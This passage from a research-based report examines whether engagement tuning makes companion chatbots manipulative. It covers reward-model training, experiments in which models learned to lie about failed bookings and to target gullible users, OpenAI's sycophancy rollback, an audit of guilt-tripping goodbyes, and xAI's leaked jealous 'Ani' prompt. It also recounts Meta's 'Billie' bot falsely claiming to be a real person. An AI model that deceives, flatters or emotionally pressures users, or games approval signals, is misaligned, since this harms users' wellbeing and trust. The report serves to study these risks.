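Meta also used selection during training. A model writes several candidate replies in a real conversation, and the one with the highest reward score becomes a training example for the next model if its score is high enough. Irvine and colleagues had named a loop of this kind as Chai's next goal. Repeating the selection can push the rate of guilt trips past the limit in the best-of-four calculation, because each new model starts from the winners of the last round. If guilt trips always scored highest, and each new model copied the winners perfectly,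 their rate among candidates would go from 5% to 18.5%, then to 56% and then to 96% in three rounds. Real training would be much slower, since Meta mixes in other data and limits how much the model can change. If the annotators disliked guilt trips, the same loop would nearly eliminate them.

Chatbots can also pick up habits that training doesn't directly reward. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model, but the chatbot's average use of them still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 per reply over 120 training steps. They concluded that the chatbot was copying and amplifying the style of earlier turns in the training conversations. If a clingy tone spread the same way, a companion could become clingier even if the company's reward model didn't favor it.

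The team tested every version after launch on randomly assigned users for a week. "Breadth" is the average share of the test period in which a user was active, and "depth" is the amount of activity among users who were active at all. The last two columns give the share of comparisons in which the reward model scored the new version's reply above the old version's.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward model win rate, user chats | Reward model win rate, internal chats |
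|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

The best results, 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth, came from different versions. Nie and colleagues say seven of the eight versions improved both measures, but by their own figures only six did, because breadth fell slightly in version 8. That drop could easily be due to chance.

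Version 12 shows that a model can be overtrained to score well on a reward model. On user chats, it outscored its predecessor 70.7% of the time, the highest rate of any version, but people used it slightly less. On internal chats, its win rate was only 43.7%. The team concluded that training had pushed the model into kinds of replies that the reward model could no longer score reliably. They set a limit of 65% for later win rates, with 60% as the ideal, and report that later versions kept to it. However, version 14 reached 68.1% on user chats and had the largest gain in breadth of any version, so the limit seems to be only a rule of thumb.

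The reward model was unreliable even under normal conditions. When the team tested it on annotators' live chats from a later batch, before training it on that batch, it matched their preferences only 50% to 55% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Training on the new batch raised this to between 63% and 67%.

### Filters, refusals and preaching

Meta's automatic classifiers checked each character when a user created or changed it and rejected any that failed a required rule. Staff reviewed the doubtful cases. During chats, the system blocked messages it classed as unsafe, whether they came from the user or the character. A new model also had to pass automated tests and a review by people trying to make it misbehave. Nie and colleagues don't list the rules or report how often the filters acted, so it's hard to know whether a possessive boyfriend character would have failed any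 of these checks.

The team treated excessive caution as a fault to train away. Annotators marked whether each reply was a "false refusal", meaning that the character had declined a harmless request. In the company's own test chats, the share of false refusals fell from 19.6% in the first version to 14.6% in the last. In user chats, it fell from 48.8% in version 9 to 20.4% in version 15. These figures come from the paper's full table of results; the main text gives lower ones for user chats. The team also tracked preachiness, and the share of replies free of it rose from 76% in version 4 to 95% in version 11.

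Most users probably welcomed fewer refusals and less preaching, since a fantasy character who won't fight a dragon, or who lectures the player about violence, doesn't work. But a companion sometimes ought to refuse or say something unwelcome, for example when a user asks it to be crueler and seems to be getting worse. A judge could easily mark "I don't want to talk to you like that" as a refusal and "you should see your friends" as preaching. Whether Meta's judges did so depends on their guidelines, which the paper doesn't include.

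Annotators also challenged characters to see whether they would stick to their descriptions, and marked and rewrote the replies that didn't. The violation rate fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. This helps users who want a character, such as a pirate, to stay in role. It would presumably also make a character described as jealous more consistently jealous, if the filters allowed that character.

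### Do longer chats show enjoyment?

The developers have a reasonable case for measuring engagement. Irvine and colleagues argue that people who find a chatbot's replies captivating will talk to it for longer and are more likely to return. Asking people to rate conversations is slow, expensive and subjective, and comparing replies with a model answer penalizes original ones. A companion exists to entertain or comfort, so whether people choose to spend time with it seems a fairer test than whether a researcher approves of its replies.

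Retention is the stronger part of this argument. Someone might answer one guilt trip out of politeness, but a person who feels bullied every night can delete the app. If guilt trips mostly annoyed people, a thirty-day retention test would count against the tactic, just as Microsoft's months of data counted against the chatbot that never understood anything.

But people also stay with partners who make them feel guilty. The argument holds only if guilt trips drive away more users than they keep, and none of these developers checked whether they do. Meta's tests of its characters lasted only a week each, so users had little time to tire of being reproached.

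None of the papers reports how often a chatbot was possessive, tried to make a user feel guilty or threatened anyone. None reports a measure of users' wellbeing, such as loneliness, sleep or time with friends, although Nie and colleagues name wellbeing among the purposes of Meta's characters. The closest measure is the share of replies with positive sentiment, which rose from 47% to 63% over the first eight versions. That measure could miss possessiveness or guilt pressure, because a reply such as "I love you so much, please don't go" also has positive sentiment. The safety violations Meta reports might include some threats or insults, but neither of its papers breaks them down by type.

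These papers therefore don't show whether engagement tuning makes companions abusive. Each company had two groups of randomly assigned users and a log of every reply, so it could have found out with little extra work by counting the guilt trips in each group.

Outsiders could still do part of this for Chai, because the company released its models and the labeled conversations. A researcher could collect a thousand goodbyes from those conversations, write a kind answer and a guilt-inducing answer of the same length to each, and see which one the reward model scores higher. The researcher could also check whether users in the conversations wrote back more often after real guilt trips. That comparison would need care, because people in the middle of a stormy romance probably write back more often whatever the companion says.

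## Does training on user approval teach manipulation?

Engagement tuning can make a companion abusive only if users reward abusive replies, by writing more or giving a thumbs-up, and training then makes such replies more likely. Researchers have tested the training step mainly with simulated users and have studied users' reactions with real people. None of the experiments below covers both steps with the same companion.

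### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started from Llama 3 8B, which Meta had already trained to be helpful and safe, and trained it further on the approval of simulated users. Another language model played each user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. If it gave probability $p_k$ to a rating of $k$, the reply's score was

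$$r=\sum_{k=1}^{10}k\,p_k$$

In each round, the researchers treated the best-scoring sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They trained the model to write more replies like those in the best conversations and fewer like those in the worst. The new model then held the next round of conversations.

The first of the four settings was therapy, where users described a destructive habit and liked replies that supported it. In the booking setting, the chatbot's booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see this and disliked hearing about errors. In the advice setting, users wondered whether to try something harmful, such as gambling, and tended to give better ratings if they went ahead. In the politics setting, users wanted agreement.

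Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. The advice chatbot left out the drawbacks of gambling, and the booking chatbot claimed to have made bookings that had failed. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist wonders about selling medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model calls the plan clever and tells her to watch the inventory so nobody notices. Training on the same kind of feedback also made Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, more harmful.

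So training can teach a model to do what users reward even when that conflicts with its earlier safety training. We can't learn from the experiment what real users reward, because the researchers' instructions determined the simulated users' tastes. Williams and colleagues admit that parts of the setup are unrealistic, such as an advice setting where harmful choices turn out well, but they argue that a small minority of real users with such tastes would be enough to cause trouble.

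### Singling out a few users

To test this, the researchers made only 2% of the users in the therapy setting "gameable", meaning willing to reward harmful replies. The other 98% preferred sound advice. The model could read background notes on each user, much as a companion chatbot reads its stored memory. The notes described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and described the others as independent. After training, the model encouraged the gameable users' bad habits and behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

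A short calculation shows why this pays. Let $q$ be the probability, given everything the model has read, that the user is gameable. Suppose a harmful reply scores $a$ points more than a good one with gameable users and $b$ points less with the rest. The harmful reply has the higher expected score when

$$qa>(1-q)b,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{q}{1-q}>\frac{b}{a}$$

If 2% of users are gameable, the odds that an unknown user is gameable are 1 to 49. With $a=b$, giving everyone harmful replies would lower the average score. But if a clue is more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among other users, giving harmful replies only to users who show it would raise the score. A model can therefore please both kinds of user if it can tell them apart.

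The clue that identifies gameable users can be unrelated to gullibility. Williams and colleagues ran further versions in which half the users were gameable. In one, the notes differed only in saying that gameable users' favorite color was red and other users' was blue, and the model learned to target people who liked red. In another, conversations with both groups began with identical text, so the model could tell them apart only by what came later in the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users.

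This matters for companion chatbots because many of them keep notes on their users and talk to them for months. If a minority of users respond to guilt by staying, a model tuned on user behavior could learn to use guilt mainly on those users. Someone testing the app with a new account might then see nothing wrong.

The therapy chatbot, however, did harm by giving people what they wanted, which is closer to flattery than to control. The booking chatbot is a better parallel to a controlling companion. When it couldn't make a booking, it sometimes tried to talk the user out of traveling, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York. Training a companion chatbot to prolong chats could similarly teach it to discourage users from going out, but this experiment didn't train on chat length or count jealous replies.

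### Remedies that didn't work well

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behavior in the therapy setting didn't fall much. The models did better on safety benchmarks, though, so a developer who relied on those scores might have thought the problem was solved.

Next, they had a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations in which the chatbot behaved harmfully. They tried several versions of this filter, including one with a written set of principles and one that graded harm on a five-point scale. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most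 of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful after training on the borderline ones that remained.

Published tests for toxicity and sycophancy mostly failed to detect the damage. Even when every user was gameable, training often didn't change the scores, and when only 2% were, the differences disappeared. Asking the models to reason before replying didn't help much either. The written reasoning almost always justified the harmful reply, usually as being good for the user, though it may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

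Repeating this training with real people would be expensive and, in the therapy setting, hard to justify ethically. Williams and colleagues instead cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on annotators' approval made models better at misleading real people about factual and coding questions.

A newer experiment, also in simulated environments, shows the same pattern with other kinds of approval. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tuned language models to win customers, votes and social media engagement. A 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and a 16.3% increase in the promotion of harmful behavior. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. The models behaved this way even when explicitly told to stay truthful.

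*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users gave Anthropic's Claude. Users gave a higher share of thumbs-ups than average to conversations with "disempowerment potential", roughly a risk that the chatbot undermines the user's own judgment. But each rating applied to a whole conversation, so users may have liked the warmth or the useful advice rather than the risky part, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply.

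### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, changed the model's hidden instructions late on April 27 to limit the damage, and began restoring the old version the next day.

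The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer training data and changes to memory. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse.

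OpenAI's checks failed too. The update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, largely because of the users' reactions. Its release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and says the company will give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

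A single failure like this can show that a problem is possible in a real product and that a company's usual checks can miss it. Because OpenAI could compare the old and new versions, it's also reasonable to conclude that the update as a whole caused the change in behavior. But we can't tell how much the thumbs data contributed, because OpenAI's account doesn't include a comparison with the same update trained without the thumbs reward. Like the models trained to be warm, the updated model gave in to users rather than acting possessive or trying to control them.

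### Goodbyes on six apps

The best evidence on companion chatbots that pressure users to stay is *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025). The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all. In three collections of real chats, 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, and the share was higher in longer chats.

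They then audited six apps. GPT-4o played a user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, and sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative. The rates were 59.0% for PolyBuzz, 57.0% for Talkie, 31.0% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app included as a contrast, gave no manipulative replies.

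The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. The rate over all 1,200 replies, including those from Flourish, is 31%.

The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. "Premature exit" suggests the user is leaving too soon, "fear of missing out" offers a reason to stay, and "emotional neglect" implies that leaving hurts the companion. The other three are pressing the user to answer, ignoring the goodbye, and physical or coercive restraint, as when a companion grabs the user's arm and says, "No, you're not going."

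Some of these replies are pushy rather than abusive, such as an offer to show the user a selfie, which a friend might also make. If we count only emotional neglect and restraint as abuse, between 8% and 13% of the replies on the five apps qualify, depending on how many contained both. That is still a lot for conversations in which a new user has sent only five messages.

### Does clinging pay?

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4. Each participant then had to send a farewell and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

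In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read a short exchange from an imaginary app and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using it. The table combines results from both experiments and the audit. The audit column gives the share of manipulative replies that used each tactic.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share in the audit | Messages sent afterward | Seconds stayed | Wish to quit the app (0–100) |
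|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.23 | 16 | 45.6 |
| Fear of missing out | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 | 43.0 |
| Restraint | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 | 73.8 |
| Pressure to respond | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 | 60.2 |
| Premature exit | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 | 47.9 |
| Emotional neglect | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 | 70.0 |

All five tactics kept people chatting longer. The widely quoted claim that manipulation raises engagement up to 14 times comes from the fear-of-missing-out reply, in which the companion says only that it wants to tell the user one more thing. The guilt-inducing reply, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", raised the average number of messages from about a quarter to just under one.

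Curiosity explained much of the effect of the fear-of-missing-out reply. Anger explained some of the extra messages people sent under every tactic, but not the extra time they spent, which suggests they protested in short bursts. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, 75% of participants repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, but one person asked, "Are you threatening me?"

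Guilt had no measurable role, which counts against the idea that users stay to apologize. But the participants had known the companion for only 15 minutes, and guilt may matter more after months. A third experiment, with 1,160 people, found no difference between chats of 5 and 15 minutes, but it tested only the fear-of-missing-out reply.

Chai's continuation label would be the same whether a user sent two angry messages or two affectionate ones, so a reward model trained on it could learn to give high scores to replies that people hate.

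In the longer term, the most abusive replies may drive users away. Restraint, emotional neglect and pressure to respond increased people's wish to quit the app, but premature exit and fear of missing out did not. Participants were reacting to a few lines on a screen, and real users might forgive a companion they love or leave one they find tiresome. Still, the results suggest that tuning on next-message data would reward all five tactics, while tuning on long-term retention would favor curiosity hooks over threats and guilt.

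Users may have some protection if they notice the manipulation. De Freitas (2026) writes in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a webinar summary, that curiosity is less likely to make people stay if they perceive manipulative intent. In an interview for Karpas's *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026), he said that people are not very good at detecting the fear-of-missing-out tactic. Readers in the experiment did, however, rate the reply using that tactic as more manipulative than the neutral one, although they didn't hold it against the app.

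### A month with a friendlier model

People may tire of a companion that works hard to befriend them, but an experiment that lasts minutes can't show this. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, by Kirk and colleagues, followed 2,028 British adults for four weeks. Participants talked for 5 to 10 minutes each weekday with one of five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, which ranged from cold and formal to intensely friendly. The friendlier versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and confided in the user.

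At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging over time and the relationship-avoiding ones more so. Attachment grew, however. People became sadder at the end of conversations over the month, and their sadness increased faster with relationship-seeking versions. People who had used those versions also had a stronger wish for future AI companionship, by nearly 6 points.

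About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that relationship-seeking versions produced one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people, compared with relationship-avoiding versions. The estimate rises to one extra case for every 11 people when comparing those who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking version to those who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding one. A month of friendlier conversation did not measurably improve emotional or social health.

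Ratings from first conversations therefore exaggerate how much people will like a friendly chatbot later, and training on them would push a model toward seeking relationships. Retention is also a less reliable way for companies to spot a bad companion, since people may keep coming back to one they enjoy less.

But in the study, liking and attachment both peaked at a moderate level of friendliness and fell at the most intense setting. If possessiveness puts people off in the same way, training on approval ratings might make a companion warm and a bit needy without teaching it to threaten users. This is a guess, because the steered models were friendly rather than abusive.

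### Did tuning produce the clinging?

Clinging keeps people chatting, but this doesn't show that engagement tuning taught companions to cling. De Freitas and colleagues say they don't know whether the behavior came from optimization, developers' prompts or fine-tuning. Every reply came from a finished product, so the audit couldn't separate these causes or rule out romance fiction in the training text.

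The clinging may also come from user-written characters. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked randomly from popular characters shown on the screen, and some of those may have been written to be jealous. Flourish's clean record shows that clinging is avoidable, but Flourish differs from the other apps in purpose, character and business model, so we can't tell which difference prevented it.

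Chai has published the most explicit account of tuning for longer chats, but it had the lowest rate of clinging among the five apps in the audit that showed any. This fits poorly with a simple explanation that blames tuning. However, Chai's models change constantly, and its rate might have been even lower without the tuning.

The mix of tactics is also odd if engagement tuning produced it. Tuning that selected whatever keeps people typing should have made fear of missing out the most common tactic, since it worked best by far and didn't make people want to quit, but it accounted for only 15.5% of the manipulative replies. The two most common tactics, premature exit and emotional neglect, were the two least effective. We might expect this mix if the companions were mostly repeating what lovers say in stories. This is far from proof, because tuning can only select from what a model already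 writes, and a hurt "You're leaving already?" may have been the most common reply before tuning.

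## Personas written by companies: leaked prompts and internal rules

At least one company, Elon Musk's xAI, has instructed a companion chatbot to be jealous. On July 14, 2025, xAI added an animated girlfriend called Ani to its chatbot Grok. Ani's persona prompt became public almost immediately.

### What xAI asked for

*xAI Ani System Prompt*, an undated copy of the prompt in English and Chinese, begins with a harmless character. Ani is 22, grew up in a small town with a dog named Dominus, dresses like a goth and is secretly a bit of a nerd. The model should talk as if Ani has just met the user and already kind of likes them. If someone is rude, it should turn cold and use phrases like "Wow, harsh".

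A later part of the prompt describes a very different relationship, in which Ani is the user's "CRAZY IN LOVE" girlfriend and the two are committed and codependent, which usually means that partners need each other to an unhealthy degree. Ani expects the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION", is "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and possessive, and shouts expletives when jealous or when someone is rude.

Further down, the prompt instructs the model to talk like a loving girlfriend instead of an assistant, be sexually explicit and initiate most of the time. It also instructs the model not to ask whether users are comfortable with a topic, because such questions feel unnatural. This removes an obvious chance for users to decline a sexual scene before it starts.

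In its prompt for the companion character Ani, xAI asked for abusive behavior, including possessiveness and jealous swearing. But the prompt is contradictory. xAI wrote that Ani has just met the user and also that she is in a committed relationship with them, and that she should respond to rudeness both coldly and by shouting. The model's handling of these conflicts depends on the chat, so we can't tell from the prompt how often Ani was jealous rather than relaxed with users.

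### Where the text comes from

On launch day, an X user called @techdevnotes posted what they said were Ani's instructions, according to Know Your Meme's *Grok Ani AI Companion*. Nobody outside xAI could be sure then that the text was real. A month later, 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was exposing the prompts for Ani and other personas.

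The best confirmation came in early 2026, when Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin quoted source code from Grok.com in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*. The Washington Post had obtained and verified the code. The quoted lines about adoration, jealousy and possessiveness match the bilingual copy word for word. xAI did not respond to the reporters' request for comment.

xAI's software probably put the prompt together from changeable parts, and the English and Chinese halves of the copy probably come from different captures of it. Both halves include the jealousy, but the Chinese isn't an exact translation of the English. The Chinese half specifies a soft, relaxed voice instead of a happy, curious one, and it rules out web searches, while the English half has rules for presenting search results.

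It isn't clear whether Ani still has these instructions in October 2026, because no later version of the prompt seems to be public. Tech Dev Notes' *Ani*, a fan profile from August 2025, calls Ani "subtly" possessive and describes the codependent relationship as a secret desire. That could reflect a softer prompt, but the same page calls Ani extremely jealous. Ani was still available in February 2026, when *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (Kantrowitz, 2026) described an anime companion that would engage in sexual fantasies "with some prodding".

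### From instruction to behavior

The leaked prompt shows what xAI asked for, but only a test with those lines removed could show how much they changed Ani's behavior.

xAI had recently run such a test on another part of Grok. In early July 2025, Grok's account on X made a series of antisemitic posts. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the company's explanation. xAI ran ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions to see which ones matter, and traced the failure to a few lines. One of them told Grok to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". The company concluded that these lines had led Grok to ignore its core values in some cases for the sake of an engaging reply.

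Willison's post is dated July 12, two days before Ani's launch. So before the launch, xAI knew how to test the effect of single lines in a prompt and had just learned that a mild request to be engaging could do damage. It hasn't published a similar test of Ani's jealousy.

A man named Carlos told The New York Times that he used to chat with Ani four or five times a day, often sexually. Conger reports in *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions* that Carlos then told Ani he was married and wanted no more intimacy. "She just went berserk on me," he said. The chatbot swore at him and expressed jealousy, as the prompt directs.

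But his long romantic history with Ani was also in the context or memory, and an employee told Siddiqui and colleagues that xAI's audio team regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations, some of which depicted sexual violence. The prompt is the simplest explanation for the jealous swearing because it includes that instruction, though the training may have made the model more likely to follow it.

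### The affection score

Ani also came with a points system. According to online guides that Conger cites, users earn points for having long conversations, sharing their hopes and dreams, and remembering earlier conversations. As they earn points, they reach levels that unlock more sexual content. Ani's lingerie outfit unlocks at Level 5, according to Tech Dev Notes. CyberLink's *Complete Guide to Ani*, a software vendor's page and a weak source, lists a score range of −10 to +15 and describes Ani as becoming warmer or more distant depending on how the user behaves.

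The score doesn't appear in the leaked prompt, so a separate part of the app presumably tracks it. MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* reported at launch that Ani became fully explicit only after a certain level of engagement. The leaked text has no such condition, and its instructions for explicit talk apply from the start. The levels may have controlled only the outfits and animations, or the app may have changed the prompt as the score rose. It could easily have done that in the line that sets Ani's mood.

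Unlike engagement tuning, which adapts the model to what users respond to, an affection score gives users a reason to change their own behavior. Ani's score and prompt encourage the same behavior. A user who mentions going out with friends risks a jealous outburst, while one who stays in and talks about their hopes earns points. Someone who has spent weeks reaching Level 5 would also lose that progress by deleting the history and starting again.

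It is less certain how much of this xAI intended. Siddiqui and colleagues write that the company deliberately told Ani to hook users and keep them chatting. The jealousy lines would plausibly have that effect, but no line in the leaked copy mentions keeping people in the app. Most of the evidence of intent comes from outside that copy. Two people told the reporters that in meeting after meeting, Musk championed "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spend conversing with the chatbot. Some of the prompts for Grok's other companions also refer openly to engagement.

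### Grok's other personas

One of those prompts, which Siddiqui and colleagues also quote, instructs the model to create a connection that leaves users "breathless and wanting more right now". Another instructs it to add a fun question or a random story if the conversation stalls. 404 Media quotes the prompt for a conspiracy theorist persona, which is supposed to sound like someone most people would call a lunatic and to keep the user engaged with follow-up questions.

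*Grok Personas*, a collection of leaked prompts, covers six more personas. They include a romantic companion, a loyal friend, a foul-mouthed comedian and "Not a Therapist", which is told to be a compassionate, professional therapist despite its name. The romantic companion is passionate and confident, takes the lead and keeps "the spark alive", but the quoted parts of its prompt include no instruction to be jealous. A romantic persona therefore doesn't need jealousy, and xAI chose to give it to Ani.

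Grok also has Rudi, a cartoon red panda that tells bedtime stories. *I tried Grok's new companion feature*, from Tom's Guide, describes how the character swears at users and openly insults them when they switch to "Bad Rudy". Users can at least easily understand the insults as a joke, because they picked a mode with "bad" in its name.

### Meta's rules on romance

Meta's best-known leaked document is a rulebook rather than a persona prompt. Reuters obtained a copy of *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, which sets out in more than 200 pages what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, approved it, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*, which carries the Reuters report.

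Meta's standards allowed romantic role-play with adults and "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed the provision on children after Reuters asked about it in August 2025. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the examples involving children were errors that contradicted the company's policies, and admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta kept the rules on romance with adults and declined to share the revised document.

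Horwitz (2025), in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, points out that the standards don't restrict chatbots from telling users they are real people or proposing to meet in person. This is weaker evidence of intent than the Ani prompt because, according to the document, the standards don't necessarily describe ideal or preferable replies, and they permit flirting without requiring it. But such rules can still affect training. A contractor judging a reply in which a chatbot claims to be human has no reason to mark it as a violation if no rule forbids it. Nothing then counteracts any other pressure toward romance, such as a preference for engaging replies.

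Two people told Horwitz that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had scolded product managers in 2024 for being too cautious about digital companions and had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta had no comment.

### Big sis Billie

Users create most characters on Meta's platforms, but Meta wrote "Big sis Billie" itself. The first version, from 2023, used the likeness of the model Kendall Jenner and offered advice as a "ride-or-die older sister". Meta deleted that version within a year but kept a variant that had a different face and still introduced itself as the user's older sister and confidante.

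In March 2025, the variant chatted on Facebook Messenger with Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired cook in New Jersey who had had a stroke and was becoming confused. His first message was the letter T. According to his daughter, every reply Billie sent after that was flirtatious. In the transcript, which ran to about a thousand words, Horwitz found no point at which Wongbandue asked for romance. Billie claimed to have feelings "beyond just sisterly love" and suggested meeting. He repeatedly asked whether it was real, and it insisted that it was. It then gave him an address in New York and a door code. He fell while hurrying to catch a train to New York and died three days later.

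A warning at the top of the chat said that AI generated the messages, but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" also appeared in small type under Billie's name, beside a blue check mark that Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic.

Meta declined to comment on the death or to explain why its chatbots may claim to be real people. In July 2026, the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) cited the case in letters to chatbot companies about older users.

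Billie courted a user under a false identity, much as a romance scammer would, but it didn't ask for money and wasn't jealous or threatening. The greeting presented Billie as an older sister, so it doesn't explain the flirting. Billie's full prompt isn't public and may have included instructions to be romantic.

However, a Reuters reporter's later test suggests the cause wasn't specific to Billie or to one confused user. Four months after the death, Billie and other Meta personas routinely proposed themselves as love interests unless the reporter firmly turned them down. They often suggested meeting in person and claimed to be real. When several characters share a habit that their descriptions don't call for, the likely source is something else they share, such as the model, its fine-tuning or a common set of instructions. The reporter's chats don't show which it was.

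### Rules written to limit attachment

A company could write the opposite kind of instruction. The spoken companion prompt described earlier required the character to be open about being an AI. In its suggested guidelines for chatbots that talk to children, the nonprofit Rithm Project cautions against bots that pretend to be real people, claim a special connection with the user or start sexualized interactions, according to Horwitz. Billie did the first two and kept flirting with a man who hadn't asked for it, and Ani's prompt requires the character to claim a special connection and start sexualized interactions.

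Companion companies publish few of their persona prompts, so it's hard to say whether Ani's is typical. The prompts that reach the newspapers are the shocking ones, because reporters have much less reason to write about a prompt that tells characters to encourage users to see their friends.

### The case for intense characters

There are good reasons to want a character with strong emotions. A companion that greets all news with the same mild approval soon feels like customer service. Ani's prompt includes instructions to be human and unpredictable, and to seem "real and three-dimensional". Jealousy is an easy way to achieve this, because it suggests the character cares what the user does when the app is closed. Adults who enjoy jealous lovers in novels can also reasonably ask for one in a chatbot.

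Some users say their companion has helped them. Vivian, who talks to Grok's male companion Valentine every day, told Conger that she had become happier and had gone back to writing poetry. Alex Cardinell, who founded the companion app Nomi AI, said that many of his users are divorced or widowed and that exploring desire with a chatbot can be safer than on a date. "You can withdraw consent extremely safely by just closing the app," he said.

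Nothing public shows that users prefer a jealous Ani. Adult uses account for "well over half" of Grok's traffic, according to a report described by Bell (2026) in *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think*, but this is evidence of demand for sexual content, and xAI could have written an equally explicit Ani without the jealousy. In the farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, companions that restrained users or reproached them for leaving made people more inclined to quit the app.

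Cardinell's point about closing the app is true and important, since leaving a violent partner is harder. But it covers only the choice between keeping the companion and leaving it. Carlos tried to keep talking to Ani without the intimacy, which led to the outburst, and he eventually deleted his chat history.

The defense also assumes that users are adults. Grok asks only for a birth year that makes the user over 18, and Common Sense Media's risk assessment *Grok and @grok on X* found that the product is poor at identifying teenagers.

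### What a user can know or refuse

The argument from choice is strongest when users know what they are choosing. Someone who opened Ani in July 2025 saw an animated girl in a black dress, with soft jazz and floating hearts, and could guess that Ani would flirt. Unless they had seen the leaked prompt, they had much less reason to expect that Ani would swear at them for paying attention to someone else.

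Users could have asked about the jealousy instructions, since that section's heading, "DO NOT MENTION UNLESS ASKED", permits an answer. But they would first have to suspect the instructions existed, and a model playing a girlfriend may answer in character. Most of the six personas in *Grok Personas* have a stricter rule that forbids the model to use the language of its instructions at all.

By August 2025, users could customize how Ani greeted them and responded to their messages, according to Tech Dev Notes. It isn't clear whether asking for a calmer Ani would override the hidden instruction to be jealous, and users can't easily find out because they see only their own instructions.

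DiResta, in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, argues that companies should make system prompts visible and keep a record of each version. xAI had announced that it would publish Grok's prompts, but DiResta thought this might turn out to be "transparency theater". Willison (2025) called the contents of Meta's rulebook grim, but also described documents like it as some of the best evidence of how these systems should behave, and wished companies were more open about them.

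Companies can publish the full document that sets out a model's character. Anthropic did this for its Claude models in January 2026, releasing a document of over 35,000 tokens (Willison, 2026). Users of a companion app don't need a character's whole script, and the company might fairly object that publishing it would spoil the fiction and help competitors copy the character. Instead, a sentence on the first screen could warn that Ani gets jealous and may swear at the user, next to a switch that turns this off.

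## Characters written by users: surveys and safety tests of character platforms

xAI wrote Ani itself, but users write most of the characters on Character.AI and similar platforms. A user fills in a character card, the platform's model plays the part, and strangers can start chatting with it within minutes. If a boyfriend on such a platform turns jealous, his author may have asked for it, or the model may play most boyfriends that way.

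### How a card works

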